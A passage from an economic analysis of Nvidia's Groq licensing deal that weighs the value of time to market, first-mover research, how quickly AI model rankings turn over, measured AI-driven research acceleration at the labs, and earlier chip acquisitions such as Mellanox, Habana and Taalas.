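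In March 2026, Huang said that power and chips were about equally scarce and that customers "couldn't double anything". His interviewer thought chips were the tighter limit in the United States. If so, most LPU sales in 2026 would have been additional. That proportion is likely to fall when chip supplies improve, which could easily happen within the 24 months Nvidia has to recover its money.

The deal may also have led Nvidia to shelve the Rubin CPX, a chip for long prompts that it presented in September 2025 and that uses cheaper memory than its main GPUs. *Nvidia Finally Admits* reports that Nvidia set the CPX aside after the Groq deal, and that vice president Ian Buck said the company was now concentrating on using LPUs to speed up decode. Valuing the deal therefore means subtracting any profit the CPX would have made and adding any money Nvidia saved by not finishing it. The two chips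 were meant for different phases of inference, so LPUs probably won't win all the customers that the CPX would have had.

When Nvidia wins a customer that would otherwise have bought chips from Cerebras or Google, all the profit from that customer is new. Nvidia also earns new profit when a customer buys more Vera Rubin systems because it can add LPUs to them. The calculation should include the profit on those extra GPUs, although it is hard to tell which customers would have bought them anyway.

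### Seventeen billion dollars and 24 days

Many defenders of the deal instead compare its price with Nvidia's resources. Shekhawat (2025), in *Why Analysts See Nvidia’s Groq Licensing Deal As A Clear Win*, reports that analysts at the brokerage Truist called the price high but small relative to Nvidia's cash and cash flow. Nvidia's operations did bring in $36.2 billion of cash in the quarter of the deal, almost three times what it paid Groq at closing.

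In the quarter of the deal, $17 billion was about 36 days' profit for Nvidia. In the 91 days to 25 October 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion, so the same sum was about 24 days' profit. Nothing about the purchase had changed, and most of the growth in profit came from Nvidia's other products. By this measure, almost any purchase looks better a year later if the buyer is growing fast enough, even one that turns out to be worthless.

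The 24 days show that Nvidia could afford the deal and that a complete failure would not have endangered the company. A company that can easily survive a loss can accept a gamble with good average returns, but the 24 days don't show that this deal had them. The same price looks very large next to the $18.5 billion Nvidia spent on research and development for all its products in that fiscal year.

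A month's lead is worth more to a company as large as Nvidia, because it can sell far more of the same product in that month. Suppose a small chip company has revenue of $100 million a year, about what Groq had. If a purchase gave it a new product 24 months early and raised its sales by the same 4.2%, it would gain $4.2 million of sales a year. Even at Nvidia's margin, the two years would bring in a little over $6 million of gross profit, which is the most the company should pay for the time alone.

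A medium-sized rival would also struggle to match Nvidia's offer. AMD shipped about one-thirteenth as much AI computing power as Nvidia in late 2025. If AMD sold LPUs in the same proportion to its accelerators as Nvidia would need to break even, its LPU sales would be less than $1 billion a year, which would yield about $1.3 billion of gross profit over two years at Nvidia's margin. This probably understates what Groq was worth to AMD, which has many more customers to win and fewer sales of its own to replace. But AMD would still need a very large gain in customers to justify paying $17 billion.

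Groq's chips were worth more to Nvidia than to Groq, because Nvidia already had the customers, the software and the GPUs that the chips needed to work with. According to Liu, Huang said at a conference that Groq by itself had "a very hard time" serving the mainstream of the market. Any price between Groq's value on its own and its value to Nvidia would have left both companies better off. The $17 billion suggests that Nvidia expected to gain at least that much, but it doesn't show how much of the gain Nvidia expected from saving time.

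A small company may still have reasons to hurry. If it will run out of money before its product is ready, a few months can decide whether it survives, so those months are worth as much as the whole company. But it usually can't borrow against that value, and its investors demand much higher returns than 10% a year, which makes later profits worth less today.

### Research on the cost of delay

Managers were arguing about what delays cost long before AI chips. Donald Reinertsen, then a McKinsey consultant, published the best-known estimate in the magazine *Electronic Business* in 1983. He calculated that launching a product six months late would reduce its total profit by about a third, while spending 50% too much on development would reduce it by only about 4%. These numbers came from a model of a single imaginary product, though people often cite them as findings about real companies. Reinertsen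 assumed that the market grew by 20% a year, prices fell by 12% a year and the product sold for five years.

His figure would make the deal much easier for Nvidia to justify. If a six-month delay cost a third of the profit from LPUs, avoiding it would be worth $17 billion if that profit would otherwise total about $51 billion over five years. At Nvidia's margin, that would take sales of about $14 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of $45 billion in the table above. The required sales are lower because the model assumes that a late product keeps earning less for the rest of its life. Someone who doubts that early leads last therefore has no reason to accept the estimate.

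*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, 1997) studied 101 companies that announced a product would be late and compared each company's share price with what the rest of the market would have predicted. On average, the announcement reduced the company's market value by 5.25%. This is good evidence that investors take delays seriously, but the lost months may not explain the whole fall, because investors may also conclude that the managers are less competent than they had thought or that the product has other problems.

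The percentage also doesn't carry over to a company like Nvidia. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in March 2026 that Nvidia's market value had reached $5 trillion. A 5.25% fall would be more than $260 billion, about 15 times the price of the Groq deal, for a delay in an optional product that Nvidia had never promised.

Other researchers have studied how much more it costs to develop the same product faster. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues asked companies to estimate how the cost of 29 innovations in chemicals, machinery and electronics would have changed with a shorter or longer schedule. In most cases a shorter schedule would have cost more, because companies would have had to run tasks in parallel and start some before they knew the results of others. Samuel Graves reviewed this and similar work in 1989 and concluded that cutting development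 time by 1% typically raised the cost by 1 to 2%.

At that rate, Nvidia could have gained time much more cheaply by speeding up an in-house project than through the Groq deal. If an LPU normally took 24 months and $2.5 billion to develop, finishing six months sooner would have cost an extra $0.6 to 1.3 billion. The Groq deal cost about $4.3 billion for every six months gained, even if it gained the full 24. Nvidia should therefore compare the purchase with the fastest sensible in-house project. Against that project, the deal gains 18 months instead of 24 and saves the cost of the faster project, so the gross profit needed to break even rises from about $7.3 billion a year to about $9 billion.

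But the estimates describe fairly small changes to ordinary schedules, and they rely on managers' judgements because no project was run twice. Costs rise much more steeply as a project approaches the shortest possible time. For chips, that limit is unusually firm because of the time a wafer spends in the factory. Also, only a few engineers have built a compiler like Groq's.

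## Whether an early lead lasts

The second premise is that arriving early brings lasting profit. If rivals can match a product within months and take back the customers, an early arrival brings only a few months of extra sales. Whether the premise holds depends partly on what "first" means. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis distinguish the inventor of a technology from the market pioneer, who first sells a product based on it, and the early leader, who has the largest share when the market starts to grow. These are often different companies. Groq invented the LPU and sold it for years without finding many customers, and Nvidia wants to be the first to sell it at scale.

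### Research on first movers

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the economic theory and evidence in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). They argued that a lead can last because the first company learns to make the product more cheaply, takes scarce supplies before others can, or has customers who would find it costly to switch. But later companies can copy the product for less than it cost to invent and can wait to see what customers want. They also gain when the technology changes and the first company is slow to abandon the old one. Lieberman and Montgomery did not conclude that moving first is usually an advantage.

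Early statistical studies were more favorable to pioneers. In 1988 William Robinson compared 1,209 established businesses selling industrial goods and found that pioneers had an average market share of 29%, against 21% for early followers and 15% for late entrants. However, his data covered only surviving businesses and relied on managers to say whether their own business was a pioneer. Managers of successful businesses may have wrongly believed that theirs was first.

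Golder and Tellis avoided both problems by reconstructing the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories from publications of the time. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed. Pioneers had an average market share of 10% and led 11% of the categories. If the 10% counts failed pioneers as zero, the survivors averaged about 19%, so leaving out the failures explains around half of the difference from Robinson's figure. Early leaders had an average share of 28%, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

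The finding that early leaders succeed is partly circular, since a company becomes an early leader by already selling more than anyone else. Most of the 50 categories were also consumer goods, where a 13-year delay is more realistic than in chips. But the high failure rate of pioneers fits Groq well. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, has said the company may have started too early.

These findings suggest that Nvidia lost little by letting Groq and Cerebras develop the market, and that a few months at the beginning seldom decide who wins. But they also suggest that a company should be large by the time demand takes off. If Huang was right that demand for very fast answers had only just emerged, an LPU that arrived 24 months later could have missed that moment.

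### What protects a lead in chips

Nvidia's best-known protection against competitors is CUDA, the software platform it released in 2007 so that programmers could use its GPUs for general calculation. When neural networks took off in 2012, researchers already had the tools to train them on Nvidia's chips, and they wrote many more. A customer who switches to another company's chips has to adapt and retest code written for CUDA, and hire or train engineers who know the new system. Many programmers never write CUDA code and instead use PyTorch, a free toolkit for building models. PyTorch can run on other chips, but often more slowly or with more bugs.

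The cost of leaving Nvidia is roughly fixed, while the savings grow with the number of chips a customer buys. Suppose switching takes 20 engineers a year and costs $20 million, and the rival's chips are 10% cheaper. A company that spends $50 million a year on chips would recover the cost in four years, while one that spends $5 billion would recover it in about two weeks. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia least against losing its largest customers, the hyperscalers and AI developers. OpenAI needed only two months to adapt three models to Jalapeño.

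AI coding agents could make switching chips cheaper still, but they are not yet very good at the work involved. Much of the work of moving a model to a new chip is writing inference and serving code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the agents' estimated success rate on such code, without human help inside OpenAI, at only 25%, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs.

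Reserved supply is a stronger barrier while chips are scarce. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to supplies, and a rival that needs the same memory or factory capacity may have to wait, however good its design is. But this does little to protect the LPU, which needs no HBM, so a competitor with a similar chip wouldn't have to wait behind Nvidia for memory. The commitments could also become a burden if demand fell.

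A company also learns from large deployments how to make its product better and more cheaply. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured this in 1994 using data on seven generations of memory chips. Each doubling of a company's total output cut its costs by about 20%, and companies learned three times as much from making a chip themselves as from one made by another company. But little of this learning carried over to the next generation. Nvidia and AMD also use the same manufacturer, TSMC, which keeps much of what it learns from making their chips and can apply it for both. Nvidia's own learning is mostly about connecting and running large systems.

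New generations of AI hardware arrive every year or two, so a lead in one generation soon loses its value. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced up to about 5.7 times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor, the GB300. A customer with limited electricity has a strong reason to replace the older system or stop buying it, and would have the same reason to buy from a rival that achieved such a gain first.

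Much of a lead can survive after a rival catches up. Google has used its TPUs in its own data centres since 2015, yet in late 2025 Nvidia still shipped about three times as much computing power and kept its gross margin at 75%. This is good evidence that Nvidia has a lasting lead in GPUs, though shortages also keep its margin high.

Not all of this applies to the LPU. Nvidia's advantage in GPUs took almost two decades to build and existed before the Groq deal. The LPU benefits from it because customers can add LPUs to GPUs they already use, but they could have done so in 2028 as well. The deal created a lasting lead only to the extent that customers who start with Nvidia's LPUs stay with them when Cerebras or someone else offers a better chip. There is no evidence of that yet, since the first racks were due to enter service only in late 2026.

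### How quickly the best model changes

Leads between AI models are shorter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine tests of coding, science, general knowledge and office work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on this index on 28 October 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November Fable was first, with OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. A day later another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, entered in third place. Gemini 4 Carbon had led for less than three weeks, and only selected users could try it.

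The lead also changed early in the year. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that OpenAI led with 50 points when version 4.0 of the index came out, followed by Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, then reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken first place.

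Small differences between the leading AI models mean little to most users. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), reports ratings from a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The ratings work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. They would prefer it to an answer from DeepSeek, which had 1,424 points, about 61% of the time.

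The index also changes often. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to agent tasks, and it has published at least two new versions since. A developer can therefore move up or down the ranking without any model changing, and scores from January and November aren't comparable. But the best companies are close together across the different versions, and in user ratings too.

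Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with published weights reached the level of the best closed models after about three months on average. However, Stanford HAI found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Open-weight models can also be small enough to run cheaply. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with only 27 billion weights, scored 52 on the index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point less than a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion weights.

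### Whether customers follow the rankings

Revenue changes more slowly than model rankings, and it doesn't always go to the company with the best model. Willison (2026) reports figures from the *Financial Times* in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July. The headline indicates that customers were choosing cheaper tools over its strongest model. OpenAI's revenue rose by 35% in less than two months to more than $40 billion, after it released GPT-5.6 in July.

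The OpenAI figure shows that a good release can bring in money very quickly. But both companies were growing fast, so the money didn't come from a collapse in Anthropic's sales. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Anthropic kept up most of that pace while first place in the rankings moved between companies. At its May to July rate, its revenue would grow sevenfold in a year.

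Businesses can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code, but contracts, security reviews and instructions tuned to one model give them reasons to stay. In a 2025 survey of about 150 technical managers, the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that only 11% had changed their main supplier of models in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the survey is old for such a fast market, but its result fits the revenue figures. An AI developer that falls behind for a few weeks probably loses few customers if it catches up with its next release.

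A model developer therefore gains less from being first, and loses less from being somewhat late, than the rankings suggest. The lasting advantage comes from having customers and regularly releasing competitive models. That would change if a developer could get so far ahead that the others stopped catching up.

### Whether leads will compound

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. The developer with the best model therefore has the best research assistant, which could help it build an even better model and extend its lead. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. If it is strong enough, future leads could last longer than today's short ones.

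Faster progress doesn't by itself lengthen a lead in time. Suppose two developers follow the same path, three months apart. When the leader's models double its speed, its lead grows over the next three months to six months of progress at the old rate. The follower then has equally good models and doubles its speed too. If both eventually work ten times as fast, the gap equals 30 months of progress at the old rate, but the follower is still three months behind. The gap in time grows only if the leader can also slow the follower down or get more chips and money than the follower can. The follower may even catch up by learning from published research, hiring the leader's staff or studying the models the leader releases.

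Compounding would therefore make a month more valuable, which supports the first premise, before it made leads last longer. The distinction matters for a developer, because one that is three months ahead and working at ten times the speed could build something that the follower had no time to respond to. It may seem small for a product sold once, like a chip.

### What the developers have measured

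The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

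Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's reasons are hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that part of its lead is knowledge that others could use quickly.

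OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which mostly measures how the company's researchers use agents, reports that by mid-August agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures, because research also depends on computing power and on the tasks that agents do worst.

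| Developer | What was measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, and Anthropic says it overstates the gain |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings |
| Anthropic | Claude's choice of the next step in difficult research | Matched the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | One judgement within a longer process |
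| Anthropic, by METR | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers only well-specified tasks |
| OpenAI | Tasks of two to four hours completed without help | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | An AI system estimated success and task length |
| OpenAI | Tasks of four to eight hours completed without help | 13% in March 2026, 35% in October | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Growth in an internal index of capability | No significant speed-up by October 2026 | Its chief described AI's contribution differently in November |

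The count of code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the figures on research steps come from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. For a lead to compound, OpenAI's models would have to improve faster, and none of the OpenAI figures measures how much faster they do. A researcher with ten agents may produce a lot of code and still wait a week for computing time.

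Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need for METR's result to be right. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Models improve through more training compute and better methods, and AI research mainly speeds up the methods. Doubling the overall rate of improvement without adding compute faster requires methods to improve three times as fast if the two contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods already contribute two-thirds.

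Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need compute. Cotra uses a simple model in which both are similarly important:

**progress in methods = √(research labour × compute for experiments)**

With the same amount of compute, doubling this progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12, which she considers a surprisingly good match. But earlier in the year METR (2026) had criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, its framing and its reliance on people's poor judgement of their own gains. The agreement between the two numbers is therefore only weak support for Cotra's estimate.

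The calculation also depends heavily on how much compute matters. If labour counted for 30% of progress instead of half, tripling progress would take about 39 times as much labour. Someone who thinks experiments are the main limit should doubt that AI help explains the doubling at Anthropic. Grendel1209, a LessWrong user, points to such a limit at OpenAI in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026). Researchers' use of AI there grew about tenfold after July, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off.

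*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) offers a less dramatic reading of Anthropic's scores. It fits METR's data with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A rival with enough chips can also build a larger model. If this reading is right, AI may still have sped up Anthropic's research, but by less than METR's main estimate suggests.

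Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up and credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more compute and organisational investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company's progress may have sped up in those few weeks, or AI may help a lot without yet raising the rate of progress. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with data.

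Part of the disagreement is about the kind of task. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with real work inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmarks implied that the best models would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. For real work, the ratios Naam gives imply that the task length at the same success rate was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's estimate for Anthropic also rests on well-specified tasks, so Anthropic's progress on messier work could be much slower.

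The rankings offer a rough test of whether one developer is pulling away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google started 2026 within two points of each other. If Anthropic had then progressed at twice the usual rate while the others did not speed up, it should have been far ahead by October, but Google took first place. The other two may have sped up just as much, Google may have kept pace by using more compute, or Anthropic may be holding back much better models. The last explanation is plausible because Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clearest when unreleased models are included. In the products customers can buy, though, AI research by AI has so far sped up progress without giving any developer a lasting lead.

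### Export controls as a test of delay

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, which comes close to an experiment on the effects of getting chips late. Developers with worse access to chips have stayed behind, but not by much. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had taken seven months on average to match the best American ones, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Alibaba and DeepSeek were in the top group in Stanford HAI's March ratings.

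It is hard to know how much of the seven months is due to the chip rules, because Chinese developers were already behind before the rules and have less money than the largest American companies. A complete loss of access would probably set them back further, since the restrictions have not fully cut off their supply. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, smugglers brought in more, and developers could for years legally rent Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia also sold China weaker versions that complied with the rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these. Training on the answers of American models, known as distillation, can also hide a shortage, because it lets a follower use less computing than the leader needed.

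The effect of the chip ban is clearer in the case of one company, DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to training on Nvidia's. The delay lasted months, and much of it came from unfamiliar hardware and software rather than a lack of computing power. It is also evidence of CUDA's strength, at least in training.

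The same rules ended Nvidia's lead in China. Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Even with CUDA and years of experience, Nvidia could not keep customers it was no longer allowed to supply, and Huawei gained a large home market in which to improve its chips and software.

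## Whether buying is faster than building

The third premise is that a purchase delivers a product sooner than the buyer's own engineers could. Groq's LPU reached full production eight months after Nvidia's deal, mainly because Groq had almost finished designing it. Other buyers have waited much longer, and some never got a product they could sell in large numbers.

These cases are hard to compare mainly because nobody knows when an in-house project that never started would have finished. The estimates below use OpenAI's Jalapeño chip as a yardstick. OpenAI hired its team in mid-2024 and planned to deploy the first chips by the end of 2026, about two and a half years later. An established chipmaker might be quicker, but design tools were worse in 2016 and 2019, so the estimates could easily be wrong by a year.

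### Nvidia and Mellanox

Peddie reports in *Nvidia's Groq tie-in* that Huang compared Groq to Mellanox in March 2026. Mellanox was an Israeli maker of network adapters and switches, which carry data between servers. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and the chips sit idle if the network is too slow.

That deal began at a breakfast on 18 November 2018, when the head of Mellanox told Huang that several companies wanted to buy Mellanox, according to *Letter From Jensen* (Huang, 2020). Nvidia made the highest bid and announced the purchase on 11 March 2019. The price was $7 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2020), the law firm that advised Mellanox. Nvidia then waited 413 days for regulators in the United States, the European Union, Mexico and finally China to approve the purchase. If the Groq deal had taken as long to close, Nvidia would have waited until February 2027 for technology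 it was already producing in August 2026.

The delay did little harm in 2019 because Mellanox's products were already on sale, and Nvidia was already buying them for its DGX AI systems and its own research supercomputers. Mellanox's quarterly revenue rose from $305 million to $429 million between the deal's announcement and its closing. Buying the company gave Nvidia control over later products and the profit on them, but didn't get it the existing products any sooner. One of the later products is Spectrum-X, an Ethernet system for AI data centres that Nvidia announced in 2023, three years after the deal closed.

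Nvidia's networking revenue reached $31 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, more than ten times the figure for fiscal 2021, according to CRN's *Nvidia Hits Record Quarterly Growth, Says It’s The ‘World’s Largest Networking Business’* (2026). In the following quarter, NVIDIA (2026) reported $14.8 billion in networking revenue, about twice what it had paid for Mellanox.

Not all of the $31 billion in revenue comes from Mellanox, because the total includes NVLink, which connects GPUs within a rack. Peddie describes Mellanox's technology as the foundation of NVLink, but Nvidia introduced NVLink in 2014, five years before it agreed to buy Mellanox. Even if only a quarter of the revenue came from Mellanox's product lines, they would have earned about $5.8 billion in gross profit in a single year at Nvidia's average margin, which is most of the purchase price.

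Mellanox is therefore a good precedent for adding another company's product to Nvidia's systems, but a poor one for paying to save time. It was also a much safer purchase than Groq. Nvidia paid less than six times Mellanox's annualised revenue, compared with about 170 times Groq's, and Mellanox equipment was already in six of the world's ten fastest supercomputers.

### Intel, Nervana and Habana

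Intel, one of the losing bidders for Mellanox, had already tried to enter the AI chip market through an acquisition. In August 2016 it bought Nervana Systems, a start-up with a design for a training chip, for $350 to 400 million, according to the analyst Patrick Kennedy. Intel said it would release a first Nervana chip in 2017. TOP500's *Intel will ship first neural network chip this year* quotes Intel's then chief executive as expecting to beat a goal of a hundredfold gain in AI performance by 2020.

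Intel never turned that chip into a product. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch* attributes some of the trouble to Flexpoint, an unusual number format that made the chip hard to program. The next version used a more common format and came out in November 2019, 39 months after the purchase. That is nine months longer than OpenAI expected to need from its first hiring to deployment, even though Intel started with an experienced team and a design.

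A month later Intel bought a second start-up, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion. Habana's inference chip, Goya, was already on sale, as Intel pointed out in its announcement, and its training chip, Gaudi, was close to release. Intel now had two training chips for the same customers and soon stopped developing Nervana's. WikiChip Fuse found this puzzling, since Nervana's design looked better on paper for connecting large numbers of chips. The site guessed that some large customers, possibly including Facebook, had preferred Habana's.

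Intel gained no time in training chips by buying Habana, because it gave up its own product, which had just begun shipping. Amazon's cloud service made Habana's Gaudi chip generally available in October 2021, 22 months after the purchase. ABI Research's *Habana Labs’ Second Generation AI Processors Strengthens Intel’s AI Strategy* also lists a supercomputer centre in San Diego among the early customers, which looked promising at the time.

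Intel launched Gaudi 2 in May 2022, early enough for the boom in AI chips that ChatGPT set off six months later, but the chip sold very little. In 2024 Intel missed its target of $500 million in Gaudi revenue, while Nvidia was earning more than $100 billion a year from data centres. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, blamed the miss on the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and "software ease of use", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel says it will miss its AI goals with Gaudi 3*.

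These problems all arose because Intel kept changing its plans. It had justified dropping Nervana by citing the benefits of a single architecture and a single set of software. Yet Gwennap's *Intel Merges Habana With Xe GPUs* describes Intel later selling GPUs, Gaudi chips and general-purpose processors with added AI circuits, all for data centres, and Gaudi's software didn't work with the other chips. Intel then planned to combine parts of Gaudi with its GPUs in a chip called Falcon Shores. A customer that adapted its models to Gaudi could therefore expect to redo much of that work within a few years. Calcalist's *Intel pulls the plug on AI chip designed to rival Nvidia* reports that in early 2025 Intel decided not to sell Falcon Shores either, and kept it as an internal test chip.

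Ynetnews' *How Intel wrecked a $2B purchase of Israeli startup* reports that everyone who spoke to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, blamed Intel's management for Habana's decline. Former employees have reason to blame the buyer, but the sequence of abandoned products supports their account. Intel bought two finished or nearly finished designs, then started again and lost the time it had gained.

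### AMD, Taalas and chips that run one model

AMD agreed to buy the Toronto start-up Taalas on 6 August 2026, for a price it didn't disclose. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains that Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip never fetches them from memory. Its first test chip ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at nearly 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas says the chip was 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 and used a tenth of the power.

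The drawback is that each chip can run only the model it was made for. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was already 19 months old when Taalas presented its results in February 2026. Taalas can partly address this because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and the company says it can have a new version ready for the factory in about two months. Production then normally takes three or four months, although a factory could shorten this by keeping partly finished wafers in stock. Customers might therefore wait three to six months for a chip that runs a new model, while the top-ranked model in 2026 sometimes changed within three weeks.

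A fixed chip also has less time to earn back its cost. If customers want a model for only one year, the chip has to earn five times as much per month as a GPU of the same price that stays useful for five years. Taalas's claimed speed could make that possible, but so far only with small models. Its second chip is for models with about 20 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need about 50 such chips. Each would hold a different part of the model, so each would need its own version of the two layers.

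Buying Taalas probably saves AMD time. Taalas started in 2023 and took about two and a half years to produce its test chip, so at the same pace AMD would not have had a comparable one until early 2029. But *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (Scott, 2026) reports that AMD has not yet said when it will sell a product based on the technology, and that the deal still needed regulatory approval in August. AMD also plans to connect the chips to its own GPUs and make them work with ROCm, its software platform, and both jobs will take time.

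### Buying a team

Meta bought Rivos mostly for its engineers. In September 2025 news organisations reported that Meta planned to buy the start-up, which was designing processors and AI accelerators. Meta didn't disclose a price, but Rivos had been seeking investment at a valuation of about $2 billion. Meta said the purchase would speed up its own chip programme. It had already offered about $800 million for the South Korean chip company FuriosaAI, which rejected the offer.

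Fourteen months after the Rivos deal, Meta doesn't seem to have named any product that came out of it. That isn't surprising, since a completely new chip begun in the autumn of 2025 would be ready around early 2028 at OpenAI's pace. If the Rivos engineers worked on chips that Meta had already started, they may have saved some months on each, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

Unconventional AI, a start-up trying to build far more energy-efficient chips, is the clearest recent example of a company buying a team to save time. In October 2026 it announced it was buying NeuReality, an Israeli start-up that had already developed several AI chips. KSL's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* reports that about 40 people would join and the companies didn't disclose the price.

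Naveen Rao, who leads Unconventional AI, had expected to spend three years on research and reach a product after five, around the end of 2030. He said AI tools had sped up the work enough for the company to finish its first test chip within a year and nearly finish its second. The company now lacked people who had taken a chip through production. "We need people who can go execute and build products," he said. Rao had already seen a promising design fail to reach customers after he sold Nervana to Intel in 2016.

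Much of the time gained in this case came before the purchase, from the AI tools. But by speeding up the early steps, the tools made experience with the later steps more urgent. That could become common if AI speeds up design work more than testing and manufacturing. Rao also sat on NeuReality's board and presumably knew the team well, which makes for a quick but not very independent choice of company to buy.

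### Getting the product by contract

Intel held talks to buy another AI chip company, SambaNova, which makes inference chips, for a reported $1.6 billion, but the talks collapsed in January 2026, according to Peddie in *OK, no wedding, but can we still date?*. A month later Intel joined a $350 million funding round for SambaNova and signed a multiyear partnership with it. SambaNova will use Intel's processors in its systems, which the two companies will sell together. Lip-Bu Tan is both Intel's chief executive and SambaNova's chairman, and Intel said he took no part in its decisions about the partnership.

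Partnering with SambaNova let Intel help sell a new inference chip, the SN50, much sooner than it could have designed one. Intel's own next inference GPU was due to reach customers in the second half of 2026, and then only as samples. The partnership also spared Intel from having to merge another chip design with its own, which it had twice failed to do. But most of the profit on the SN50 will go to SambaNova, and Intel has no control over the chip's successor.

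OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is the best example of how quickly a buyer can get computing capacity without owning the hardware. On 14 January 2026 the companies announced that Cerebras would supply up to 750 megawatts of capacity through 2028, in a deal worth more than $10 billion. Four weeks later OpenAI released a coding model on Cerebras chips that could write more than 1,000 tokens per second. Four weeks was very fast, even though the release was a preview of a fairly small model and some of the work was already done, because Cerebras had been running OpenAI's open-weight models since the previous August.

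OpenAI's deal with Cerebras is the only case in which the date for an in-house alternative is reasonably clear, because OpenAI was building its own chip, Jalapeño, at the same time. Cerebras gave OpenAI fast inference about ten months before the planned start of Jalapeño's deployment, and almost two years before most of Jalapeño's output is due. The two chips aren't perfect substitutes, but the estimates for the purchases all rest on weaker evidence.

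Under the Broadcom contract that led to Jalapeño, OpenAI paid for engineering rather than a finished product. In October 2025 the two companies announced plans for 10 gigawatts of these accelerators by the end of 2029. Broadcom's help probably shortened the design stage. Without it, OpenAI would have had to hire a second large group of specialists or buy a company that employed them.

The table brings the cases together. The in-house dates are estimates except where marked.

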